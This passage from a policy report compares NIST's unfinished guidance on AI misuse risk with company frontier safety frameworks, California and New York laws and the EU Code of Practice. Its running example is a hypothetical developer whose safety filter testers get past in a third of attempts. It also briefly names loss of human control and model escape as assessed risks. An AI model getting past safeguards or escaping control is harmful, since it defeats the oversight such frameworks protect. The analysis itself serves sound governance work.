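The templates help a developer describe a model and the data that went into it, whereas Objective 7 covers how the developer tested for misuse and why it released the model. Larkfield could complete a template without mentioning the novice attacker. It could also add its uplift study to the same document, so a common format might still make that kind of disclosure easier.

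### Objective by objective

The table compares the second draft with later NIST documents. "Partly" means that a newer document covers some of the same practices, even if it is a draft or is about more than misuse.

| Objective of the second draft | Covered by newer NIST documents? | Which ones | What has no known successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Not at all | None known | Forecasting abilities before training; threat profiles |
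| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Not at all | None known | Choosing protections in advance; staff, money and timetable |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access | Partly | Cyber AI Profile (draft); control overlays | Delaying or halting development if the risk of theft is too high |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Partly, and more than any other | AI 800-2 (draft); AI 800-3; SP 2400-801 (draft) | Red-teaming of safeguards; advice specific to biology, chemistry and hacking |
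| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | Partly for safeguards, not at all for the release decision | SP 2400-102 (draft) | Matching safeguards to risk; judging the remaining risk; delaying a release |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Partly | IR 8621, a workshop report | Protection for people who report problems; promises not to sue researchers; rewards for finding flaws |
| 7. Disclose risk management practices | Partly | Documentation templates (draft) | Publishing the basis for a release; sharing reports of misuse |

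The table marks no part of the draft as fully replaced. Measurement comes closest, and NIST's new platform for grading models, which Kelley reported in July, is further evidence that the agency is putting its effort there. Even on measurement, the newer documents are mostly about method, so a statistician could apply AI 800-3 correctly to a benchmark that tests for the wrong danger. None of the newer documents is known to replace the second draft's two long appendices on particular dangers.

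The clearest gap in the newer guidance is the release decision. Larkfield could now put a sounder margin of error around its 15 points than it could have in January 2025, but it would still need the dormant second draft for NIST's advice on what to do with the result. Disclosure is better covered, because the documentation templates could carry some of the same information.

NIST's older, more general documents partly substitute for the misuse guidance. AISI told readers to use that guidance with the AI Risk Management Framework, its companion on generative AI, and SP 800-30, a guide to assessing risks to information systems. All three are final, and a company can use them to organise its planning. But AISI knew about all three when it decided that developers of the most powerful models needed more specific guidance.

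NIST may have carried on with measurement and left the rest for several reasons. Measurement is its traditional work, and Lutnick made testing one of the centre's main tasks. The methods for measuring misuse were also immature, so improving them first is defensible. Advice on measurement is easier to defend politically too, because explaining how to calculate a confidence interval gives no company a reason to postpone a product. A list of circumstances in which to delay a release might look like the regulation that Lutnick had criticised. None of this proves that officials deliberately avoided the subject of misuse, and the incident work, which includes misuse, suggests that they did not avoid it everywhere.

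## Do AI companies still cite the drafts?

OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta do not mention either draft of the misuse guidance in their current frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. All but Meta cite other NIST publications. Much of what Microsoft and Meta promise resembles the second draft, but this does not show that NIST influenced them, because companies had begun publishing such frameworks before the first draft appeared.

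### Four current frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists two standards that inform the company's approach: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI (OpenAI, 2026).

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the most references to NIST. It cites the AI RMF; SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls; and SP 800-218, a guide to writing secure software. xAI (2026) cites the AI RMF and bases its information security on SP 800-171, a guide for contractors on protecting sensitive government information. Searching xAI's framework for "800-1" finds only "800-171". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* does not refer to NIST.

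None of these four companies relies on the drafts or mentions them. Each cites either only other NIST work or no NIST work.

| Company | Date of framework | Wording about NIST | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28 May 2026 | "informed by" standards that include "the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" | Cites other NIST work only |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | "leading standards and frameworks, such as NIST SP 800-53, NIST 800-218"; also says "we leverage" the AI RMF | Cites other NIST work only |
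| xAI | 30 June 2026 | "references standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework"; security "based on the NIST 800-171 Rev.3 framework" | Cites other NIST work only |
| Meta | 7 April 2026 | None | Cites no NIST work |

Some companies say more than others about how they use the documents they cite. OpenAI refers to the AI RMF once and does not say which parts it uses. xAI says that during annual reviews it evaluates the standards it cites. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft goes further and organises its wider AI work around the AI RMF's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

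### Five companies still to be classified

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere are not known to cite the drafts, but any of them could fall into any of the four groups once their frameworks are read in full. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists all five among twelve companies with such policies.

There are a few clues about three companies, Anthropic, Amazon and NVIDIA. Anthropic announced a new compliance framework shortly before California's law took effect in January 2026. In the announcement, it traced much of the framework's content to its own 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and did not mention NIST. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* reports that the company has been certified under ISO 42001. Amazon connects its framework to commitments that AI companies made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024.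 NVIDIA is not currently developing any of the most capable models, according to *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), so it has less reason than the others to cite guidance for developers of such models.

Companies may also cite NIST in system cards (the reports they publish with new models) or in unpublished internal manuals. A few references to the drafts could therefore exist outside the four frameworks in the table.

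### Changes since 2025

No company is known to have cited the drafts and later removed the reference. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) came out about a month after the second draft, while NIST was still taking comments on it. The 2025 version of the framework cited the two security publications but not the AI RMF, which Microsoft added a year later. Trump had revoked the order behind the misuse guidance long before that addition, so the change of policy evidently did not stop Microsoft from citing NIST.

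In December 2025, xAI (2025) cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001 and the practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. By June 2026, it had removed only the reference to the Forum. Meta (2025) did not name NIST in the main text of its February 2025 framework, though the archived copy lacks most of the footnotes.

### Why companies might not mention the drafts

The four companies' frameworks might not have mentioned the misuse guidance even if NIST had finished it, though its draft status is the most obvious explanation for the omission. None of the frameworks names AI 600-1 or SP 800-218A, two related documents that NIST did finish. Microsoft cites SP 800-218 but not its AI version, SP 800-218A.

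Companies may also prefer standards they can prove they meet. Outside auditors can certify a company under ISO 42001 or ISO 27001, an information security standard, and Microsoft maintains a public catalogue of its certifications. A company that followed the misuse guidance would have no certificate to show customers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI RMF does not come with a certificate either. The AI RMF is, however, final, well known and broad enough to cover almost any AI product.

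The purpose of the frameworks may also matter. OpenAI wrote its framework largely to satisfy particular laws, and a lawyer might advise against naming an unfinished federal draft in such a document because people could then ask whether the company followed every practice in the draft. This is a guess, since none of the companies has explained what it left out.

A company that doesn't cite the drafts hasn't necessarily rejected them. Microsoft's joint testing project with NIST is meant to cover "misuse pathways", which is close to the subject of the drafts, and Microsoft's staff may well use the guidance without citing it.

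### Assessing risk before deployment

Another way to look for the draft's advice is to compare it with companies' promises. Microsoft and Meta are useful to compare because, of the four companies, Microsoft cites the most NIST publications and Meta cites none. If citations were a good guide to practice, Microsoft's promises should be closer to the draft.

AISI advised developers to forecast a model's dangers from similar models, describe who might misuse it and how, test it, and judge the remaining risk before release. Meta plans to do all of this. It compares each planned model with its own and other companies' models to find a "reference class", much like AISI's proxy models. Its threat scenarios distinguish skilled from unskilled attackers. In one, a small group with low or moderate skill gains enough scientific ability to carry out complex chemical or biological work. Larkfield's novice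 would fit this scenario well.

Meta starts with tests that need few resources and moves to harder ones if necessary, as AISI recommended. For hacking, it first gives a model simple challenges and allows ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and can stop testing. Otherwise it provisionally rates the risk "high" and does not deploy the model until it has run more realistic tests.

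The 75 per cent figure is more cautious than it sounds. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>.

This reaches 75 per cent when *p* is about 13 per cent, so a model that fails a typical simple challenge seven times out of eight would be close to triggering the harder tests.

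Microsoft also uses two stages, but the first is less direct. It tests general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, starting during initial training and repeating up to deployment. If a model shows frontier-level ability, Microsoft then assesses it more deeply for specific dangers, including weapons and cyberattacks. This saves Microsoft from running expensive tests on weak models. But a model trained mainly on biology might be dangerous without doing especially well at general reasoning. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early warning for now, and intends to test for the dangers more directly as methods improve.

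Both companies depart from the second draft by describing in advance which risks they would not accept. In its first draft, AISI had recommended setting risk thresholds, but it removed that advice from the second. Under Microsoft's framework, a model is "high" risk if it gives a person with a general scientific or technical education "meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Microsoft will not deploy such a model until safeguards bring the risk down to medium or low. The framework does not define "meaningful", so Microsoft could argue either way about whether an uplift of 15 percentage points, like Larkfield's, qualifies.

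Meta gives some numbers, which AISI never did. As an example of its criteria for releasing a model above the moderate level, it says the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on BioTIER, a test about information that could help someone develop biological weapons. When testers use a typical set of attacks on the safeguards, the requirement falls to 40 per cent, so a model could meet it while giving unsafe answers to 60 per cent of the questions. Larkfield's filter, which government testers in the earlier example got past in a third of attempts, would easily meet this second requirement. Meta says it may raise these figures for riskier models and that they are only part of the evidence it would need. But because Meta published them, outsiders can argue that they are too low.

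The companies also differ on what to do when safeguards are not good enough. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, whereas AISI's advice on release was only to consider modifying or delaying it. In 2026, Meta changed "Stop development" to "Develop with mitigations" at its "critical" level, and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at its "high" level.

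It is hard to tell how much difference Meta's change will make, although it looks like a large retreat. The 2025 version already allowed work on a critical model to resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards. Meta also widened the definition of a dangerous model. In 2025 a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without it. Now a model reaches the high level if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and the critical level if continuing to develop it could. More models should meet this definition, but Meta has more freedom to proceed with them.

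### Three different baselines

AISI told developers to compare a model with what attackers could already do, but did not specify as of what date. Companies have chosen different dates, so they could disagree about whether the same model is dangerous.

In one of its tiers for weapons risks, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Microsoft's comparison is with the tools and information available now, including open-weight models. Meta decides which catastrophes to cover by asking what people could do without general-purpose AI, but it defines an uplift study as one whose control group may use existing AI models.

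Larkfield's study shows why the choice of baseline matters. It measured an uplift of 15 points over the internet alone, which is roughly what OpenAI's baseline would give. Microsoft's baseline would give only 5 points if anybody can download last year's best model.

A fixed baseline like OpenAI's is better for tracking how far AI as a whole has increased the danger, because it captures the accumulated increase that Microsoft's can miss. But as better tools become widely available, more and more models will count as dangerous under a fixed baseline, even if withholding any one of them would barely slow an attacker down. Microsoft's baseline is therefore better for deciding whether one release will make a difference.

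### Protecting model weights

AISI advised developers to assess the risk that someone, including an employee, might steal a model's weights, and to match their security to that risk. Microsoft's framework takes a similar approach. Any model that goes through its first stage of testing gets basic protection, and models with high or critical risk get more. For a high-risk model, Microsoft aims to stop most criminal groups and insiders by encrypting the weights, limiting access to them and hiring people to attempt a theft. For a critical-risk model, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network, and it admits that security practices for such models need more work.

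Meta also promises to tighten access to the weights of dangerous models, but at the critical level it promises to prevent theft and tampering only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This is looser than AISI's advice on theft, because it would let Meta cite cost as a reason for weaker security. The condition does not apply at the high level, which is less dangerous. However, Meta will continue developing a critical model only if its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

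Meta may also publish a model's weights, which would make their theft irrelevant. Meta says that if it is considering this, it will first train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable other people could make it. This partly answers how developers of open models can show that a release is safe when anyone can alter the model afterwards, a question the second draft left difficult.

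### Disclosing methods and results

Meta promises more disclosure than Microsoft. It will publish a "preparedness report" for each full release of a frontier model, whether or not it releases the weights. The report will cover the test results, how testers got the best performance from the model, how much time and money they spent, what access they had and why Meta decided to release the model. If Meta leaves something out, it will explain why as far as it safely can. These commitments match most of AISI's advice on transparency reports, and most of them are new since 2025, when Meta referred more generally to model cards and research papers.

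Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's abilities, limits and risk rating, and about the relevant evaluations. Its staff must record the methods and assumptions behind each evaluation, but the framework contains no general promise to publish them. Microsoft also plans to give businesses that build on its models a summary of the test results and safeguards, which AISI also recommended.

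Both companies would hold back some dangerous details, in line with the second draft. AISI suggested reporting confirmed misuse to public incident databases. Neither company promises to do this, although both have procedures for reporting serious incidents to others.

Companies may not keep all the promises in their frameworks, but some have at least published evaluation results. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports how that model performed, following an earlier report on another Amazon model.

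Whether a company cites NIST is a poor guide to whether it does what AISI recommended. Meta's framework is about as close overall to the second draft as Microsoft's, and closer on disclosure. xAI, by contrast, cites two NIST publications, but it refers to "risk tiers" without listing them and promises to document its results without promising to publish them.

### Did the drafts influence the companies?

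The idea of a frontier safety framework is older than the drafts, so companies with similar practices did not necessarily take them from NIST. METR says that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first such policy dates from September of that year, ten months before the first draft. Microsoft and fifteen other organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, two months before the draft.

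Several companies name these earlier sources. OpenAI says its approach draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. Microsoft and Amazon trace their frameworks to the May 2024 commitments, as Meta did in 2025. These statements are good evidence of where the basic idea came from, but companies may not list every document that shaped the details.

Even the details that company policies share with the drafts can come from a common source. In 2025 Microsoft assessed any model whose initial training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and Meta now uses the same figure as one of its two tests for a frontier model. The figure appeared in Biden's executive order of October 2023, so the companies could have adopted it without reading anything by AISI.

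The companies may also have influenced AISI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) gave the industry's recommended changes to the first draft. GovAI, a research organisation, told NIST that developers of the most capable models should have safety frameworks of the kind set out in the May 2024 commitments. It also argued against basing release decisions on risk thresholds, which combine the probability and severity of harm. It wanted NIST to allow capability thresholds as well, which set out the safeguards a model would need if it had certain capabilities. AISI removed the risk thresholds from its second draft. Microsoft and OpenAI use something close to capability thresholds, so on this point their practice is closer to GovAI's advice than to either draft.

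Timing is more useful for practices that companies added later. Unlike the 2025 version, Microsoft's 2026 framework has a passage on modelling risks by scenario, type of attacker and technical obstacle. The passage resembles AISI's advice on threat profiles, so Microsoft could have taken it from the second draft. But the change log describes the 2026 version as an update following new laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those are at least as likely to be the source.

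Meta, by contrast, already had reference classes and threat scenarios in the framework it published on 3 February 2025, 19 days after the second draft. A large company is unlikely to have written and approved them in response to that draft so quickly, though Meta's staff could have read the first draft the previous summer. The vocabulary does not suggest copying either, since none of the four current frameworks uses AISI's terms "threat profile" or "proxy model", even when describing much the same thing.

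## What do laws and industry bodies refer to instead?

Laws in California and New York require the largest AI developers to explain how they use national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but don't specify which texts count. The European Union's Code of Practice covers most of the same topics as the misuse guidance and has more legal weight. Neither the California law nor the EU code's safety chapter cites either draft.

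### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it.

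Section 22757.12(a)(1) of California's Business and Professions Code requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature did not define those terms or mention NIST.

The stronger of two objections to counting the misuse guidance as a national standard is that AISI never finished it. A company would have trouble explaining why a text that NIST still labels a draft is a national standard. The other objection, that AISI called the guidance voluntary, is weak in practice. OpenAI lists NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, among its standards in a document it wrote partly for SB 53. Elsewhere in that law, the legislature refers to federal "guidance documents"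 that state standards, so it evidently thought guidance could contain standards.

The guidance also fits poorly in the third category, industry-consensus best practice. A government institute wrote it, and commenters on the first draft disagreed about matters as basic as risk thresholds. But some of its practices might qualify on their own. For example, Microsoft and Meta both start with tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones, and a developer could call that a consensus practice without mentioning AISI.

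SB 53 allows a company to cite the draft but does not require it to. The law requires only a description of the developer's approach. The Governor of California (2025) summarised the duty more strictly, as describing how the company "has incorporated" these standards and practices. That wording suggests that a company could not simply answer that it uses none, though it would still choose which ones to use.

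If a large developer did promise in its framework to follow the misuse guidance, the promise would be enforceable, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of such a company's own framework. Proving a violation would be difficult, though, since AISI let developers replace any practice with another and phrased much of its advice as things to "consider". The penalty for a single violation is also small for these companies, at no more than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

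Federal guidance could matter in two other parts of the law. California's emergency services office may accept compliance with a federal guidance document in place of the state's own rules on reporting serious incidents. The misuse guidance would not qualify because it sets no reporting deadlines, whereas California generally requires reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's technology department must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account thresholds in federal guidance. AISI's definition of a dual-use foundation model might interest the department, although it came from the revoked order.

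### How much misuse does SB 53 cover?

The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. One such risk is expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The case of Larkfield's novice would qualify if the agent could harm that many people.

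The definition counts cyberattacks only if the model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital might therefore fall outside it if a criminal directed the model step by step, whereas AISI's appendix on hacking covers such cases. The definition also omits sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, which the second draft includes. However, the definition includes a model escaping its developer's control, which AISI left for other guidance.

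SB 53 is clearer than the second draft about the baseline for marginal risk. A developer may disregard the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. Availability from a competitor's model does not count, which avoids the gradual accumulation of risk that AISI's moving baseline allows. However, the exclusion is about information, and much of what a novice gains from a model may be help with failed experiments, which is harder to compare with a book.

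Many companies would have few duties under the law. Suppose Larkfield has a model over the computing threshold but revenue of $300 million. It would have to publish a short report with facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would not need a framework or a published risk assessment, so the provision on standards would not apply. If it closed a customer's account for trying to get a suspicious order past a DNA supplier, it would not have to tell the state, because no harm had yet resulted.

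### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

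The standards provision in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, section 1421(1)(a), has nearly the same wording as California's. It requires slightly more, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating the standards. The legislature again left the terms undefined and did not name NIST in the provision, so NIST's draft is in the same position as in California.

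New York's law differs more from California's in who will apply it. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules, including considering additional reporting or publication requirements. California gave its agency no similar power, according to Cooley. The New York office could conceivably tell developers which standards to address in their frameworks, though it would probably choose finished documents rather than drafts.

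The amendments removed the part of the law in which federal guidance might have mattered most. The original version barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required them to hire an independent auditor every year. To decide what was unreasonable, a court would have needed some measure of good practice, and NIST's guidance would have been an obvious candidate. Under the amended law, a court is more likely to ask whether the company published the required documents, told the truth in them and did what it had promised. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

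### Proposals in Congress

The most ambitious federal proposal for the centre is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. The draft has a section on the centre, which was still called CAISI at the time. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft incorporates an older bipartisan bill to establish CAISI in law. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts the proposed funding at $100 million a year, partly for setting standards. That is five times the amount in the narrower bill that the House Science Committee approved later that month.

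Large developers would have to publish a frontier AI framework, as in California, and all frontier developers would report critical safety incidents to CAISI's director. The main addition is that each large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by CAISI, to check twice a year whether the company was complying and whether its framework was adequate. CAISI would receive the results. Roll Call (2026) reported penalties of up to $1 million a day.

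The verifiers would need criteria for judging whether a framework is adequate. CAISI would be a natural choice to write these criteria, since it would license the verifiers, and it could draw on the misuse guidance for a long list of things to check. It would also have to say how much risk is too much, which AISI left out of the guidance.

The proposal would also restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper thinks this could override the state laws on frontier developers, including the provisions on standards in California and New York. The White House had urged Congress in March to override state AI laws. OpenAI made a related proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises it as turning the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law, overriding the states, and strengthening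 CAISI.

Copying SB 53 into federal law would not settle who writes the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to start formal standard-setting and enforce the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures. It adds that a law with fixed text is hard to keep up to date. A federal agency with these powers could do much more than NIST did with the misuse guidance. But the White House wanted industry to lead on standards, and in March it told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI.

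### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent AI experts whom the European Commission appointed.

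Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign. The European Commission confirms in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, and it promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was not on the list, so it has to show compliance in some other way. Only a few of the signatories make models advanced enough for the safety and security chapter to apply.

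Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of human control over a model. The first three can involve deliberate misuse. When companies look for further risks, they draw on examples that include sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

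| Subject | Second draft of the misuse guidance | EU chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Consider the risk in light of the company's own tolerances | Define and justify measurable risk tiers in advance |
| Risk is too high | Decide whether to modify or delay the release | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Outside testers | Independence is one factor in choosing a red team | Use independent evaluators, with limited exceptions |
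| Theft of the model | Security in proportion to risk, "if necessary" | Protect against specified attackers, unless a more capable open model exists |
| Incidents | Share confirmed misuse with databases and other developers | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Disclosure | Publish transparency reports | Send a full report to the AI Office; publish a summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |

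The first two rows differ most in force. Larkfield would have to state in its framework how much help to a novice was too much. If it had set the limit at an uplift of 10 percentage points, its result of 15 would require it to add safeguards and reassess before release. The chapter has no numerical limits either, so Larkfield could have chosen 20 points, but it would have had to justify that choice to a regulator. It would also need a safety margin and an estimate of when it would build a model that exceeded its highest tier so far.

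The chapter is also more exact about testing. Testers must get at least as much out of a model as the likely misusers could, which AISI also advised. But Samwald and colleagues add that most evaluations need at least 20 business days, and that the company must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They list adequate sample size and statistical power among the signs of a sound study, so an uplift study with 20 people in each group would raise questions about whether it was large enough.

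A company must plan for theft by, at minimum, insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. AISI let developers decide which attackers to worry about. The exemption for models less capable than an open model makes sense, since few people would steal a model when they could download a better one.

Outside researchers get firmer protection than under the second draft. A company may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot block or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Companies must also keep records of near misses connected to serious incidents.

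The second draft is still better in some respects. AISI listed what a threat profile should contain, whereas the EU chapter requires only "appropriate" scenarios. The chapter also has nothing to match AISI's 28 pages on biology, chemistry and hacking, so it would teach a company less about how a novice might fail in a laboratory or why refusals work poorly against hackers. AISI wanted regular public reports with as much detail as was safe, but under the code the detailed version goes to the AI Office, so the public may see less.

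Samwald and colleagues do not cite NIST. They name only one outside guide to securing models, RAND's report on protecting model weights, as an example of "relevant guidance" that companies can compare their security with. A signatory could use the misuse guidance in the same way. Some ideas, such as the margin of safety, overlap with NIST's, but as with the companies' frameworks, this is weak evidence of borrowing.

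### The Frontier Model Forum

American state laws refer to "industry-consensus best practices", and the Frontier Model Forum is probably the best source for these. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *Publications* lists five technical reports on carrying out frontier safety frameworks, which cover capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and cyber risks. The first appeared in April 2025, a month after comments on the second draft closed. Shorter papers cover topics such as safeguards against biological misuse and incident reporting.

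The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) is closest to Objective 5 of the misuse guidance. It describes the safeguards that members use or are researching, and their known limitations. The threats it considers include the misuse of AI to attack critical infrastructure. It leaves out company security, risk governance and safety culture, which AISI covered under Objectives 2 and 3. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member has published a framework identifying advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It acknowledges that companies find it hard to set thresholds for those risks and to tell which safeguards are enough.

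Unlike the second draft, these reports can be expanded by the Forum as models change. Their weakness is that the Forum's members are the companies whose conduct is in question, which makes the reports a poor guide to what the public should expect of the industry. They would still be convincing evidence if California's attorney general wanted to argue that a member's safeguards fell short of good practice.

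The Forum's list also suggests that companies quickly lost interest in the misuse guidance. It includes a September 2024 response to the first draft but none to the second. On 14 March 2025, the day before comments on the second draft closed, the Forum instead answered the White House's request for views on its AI Action Plan. The Forum stayed interested in NIST's other work. In September 2025 it commented on a planned NIST standard for testing AI, and in March 2026 it commented on a NIST project on the security of AI agents.

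### ISO/IEC standards and British guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, which OpenAI cites, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An organisation must consider "foreseeable misuse" when it assesses how an AI system could affect people and society. But the standard applies equally to a bank and to a developer like Larkfield, and it includes no method for testing whether a model helps with weapons and no limit on acceptable uplift. A related standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives general guidance on managing AI risks. Both clearly count as international standards under the state laws, so a company can satisfy that part of its description by citing documents that contain little about severe misuse.

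Early in 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published guidance much closer to the subject, a set of principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and describes them, then collects evidence that they work, plans further checks after release, and explains why all this is sufficient. Larkfield could use these steps to decide whether a filter that testers get past in a third of attempts is good enough. The principles cover only part of the second draft, since they are mainly about safeguards and not about forecasting a model's abilities or preventing its theft. They have no legal force, and an American company might hesitate to present them as a national standard in California, although it could cite them as good practice.

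The Forum's reports and the British principles may mention AISI's drafts in their notes. Such mentions would show that specialists had read the drafts, but would not give them legal standing.

### The reference points compared

Among these texts, only the EU chapter comes close to covering the whole life of a model as the second draft does.

| Text | Author | Legal force | Public availability | Coverage of misuse |
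|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse guidance, second draft | AISI, within NIST | None | Free | From forecasting to disclosure, with detailed advice on biology, chemistry and hacking |
| SB 53 | California legislature | Binding on developers | Free | Help with weapons and unsupervised cyberattacks, above a set scale of harm |
| RAISE Act, as amended | New York legislature | Binding from January 2027 | Free | Same as SB 53 |
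| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Obernolte and Trahan | None unless Congress passes it | Free | "Catastrophic risk", with checks by licensed verifiers |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Experts appointed by the European Commission | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Free | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, through the whole life of a model |
| Technical reports | Frontier Model Forum | None | Free | Tests, thresholds and safeguards; little on company governance |
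| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | Voluntary, but auditors can certify compliance | For sale | Foreseeable misuse, in general terms |
| Principles for evaluating safeguards | UK AI Security Institute | None | Free | Whether safeguards against misuse work |

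## How much was lost when no final version came?

The loss was limited, because anyone can still read AISI's draft and the final version would also have been voluntary. But finalizing it would have brought a last round of corrections and the official standing that makes courts, buyers and lawmakers more willing to rely on a document. Nobody is known to have measured how much such guidance changes what AI companies do, so the effect on safety is uncertain.

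### Comparing companies and helping small ones

In its 2024 plan for international work on AI standards, NIST said that standards let developers "measure and evaluate their systems in comparable ways" and help companies, "especially lower-resourced ones", to innovate with confidence. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a paper NIST commissioned, repeats both claims. NIST could have made the same claims about the misuse guidance.

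If most developers had adopted the guidance, outsiders could have compared how they worked, such as whether Larkfield and a rival had both considered a novice attacker and how each had tested its safeguards. They could not have compared the companies' judgements about acceptable risk, because AISI let every developer apply its own tolerances. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked NIST to partly address this by recommending that companies decide which risks are unacceptable before they measure them. Companies could still have chosen different limits, but they would have found it harder to pick ones that suited their results.

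Records also have to be useful to their readers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned that vague documentation often fails to achieve its purpose. It wanted AISI to explain what each recommended record was for, and it wanted developers to consult the intended readers. The argument about comparison is therefore fairly strong if the final version would have adopted these requests, and weaker if it would have repeated the second draft.

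Small developers lost less than it may seem, because few of them train models that fit the definition of a dual-use foundation model, and those that do can still learn from the draft how to write a threat profile. But a small company may hesitate to build its procedures around a text that NIST could still change, or to spend money on following it without some return.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) argued that companies that follow good practice would face fewer lawsuits, attract staff and investors, and compete better for government contracts. It cited a report by the consultancy Bain that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI got twice the profit impact from their AI work. This is weak evidence, because well-run companies may be better at both. The point about contracts is more convincing. A government buyer can write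 a finished NIST publication into a contract much more easily than a draft, so Larkfield would have had a clearer reason to follow the final version.

### Reasonable care in court

The Institute for Security and Technology's point about lawsuits depends mostly on the law of negligence. In the United States, someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A well-known formula from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, treats leaving out a precaution as careless if

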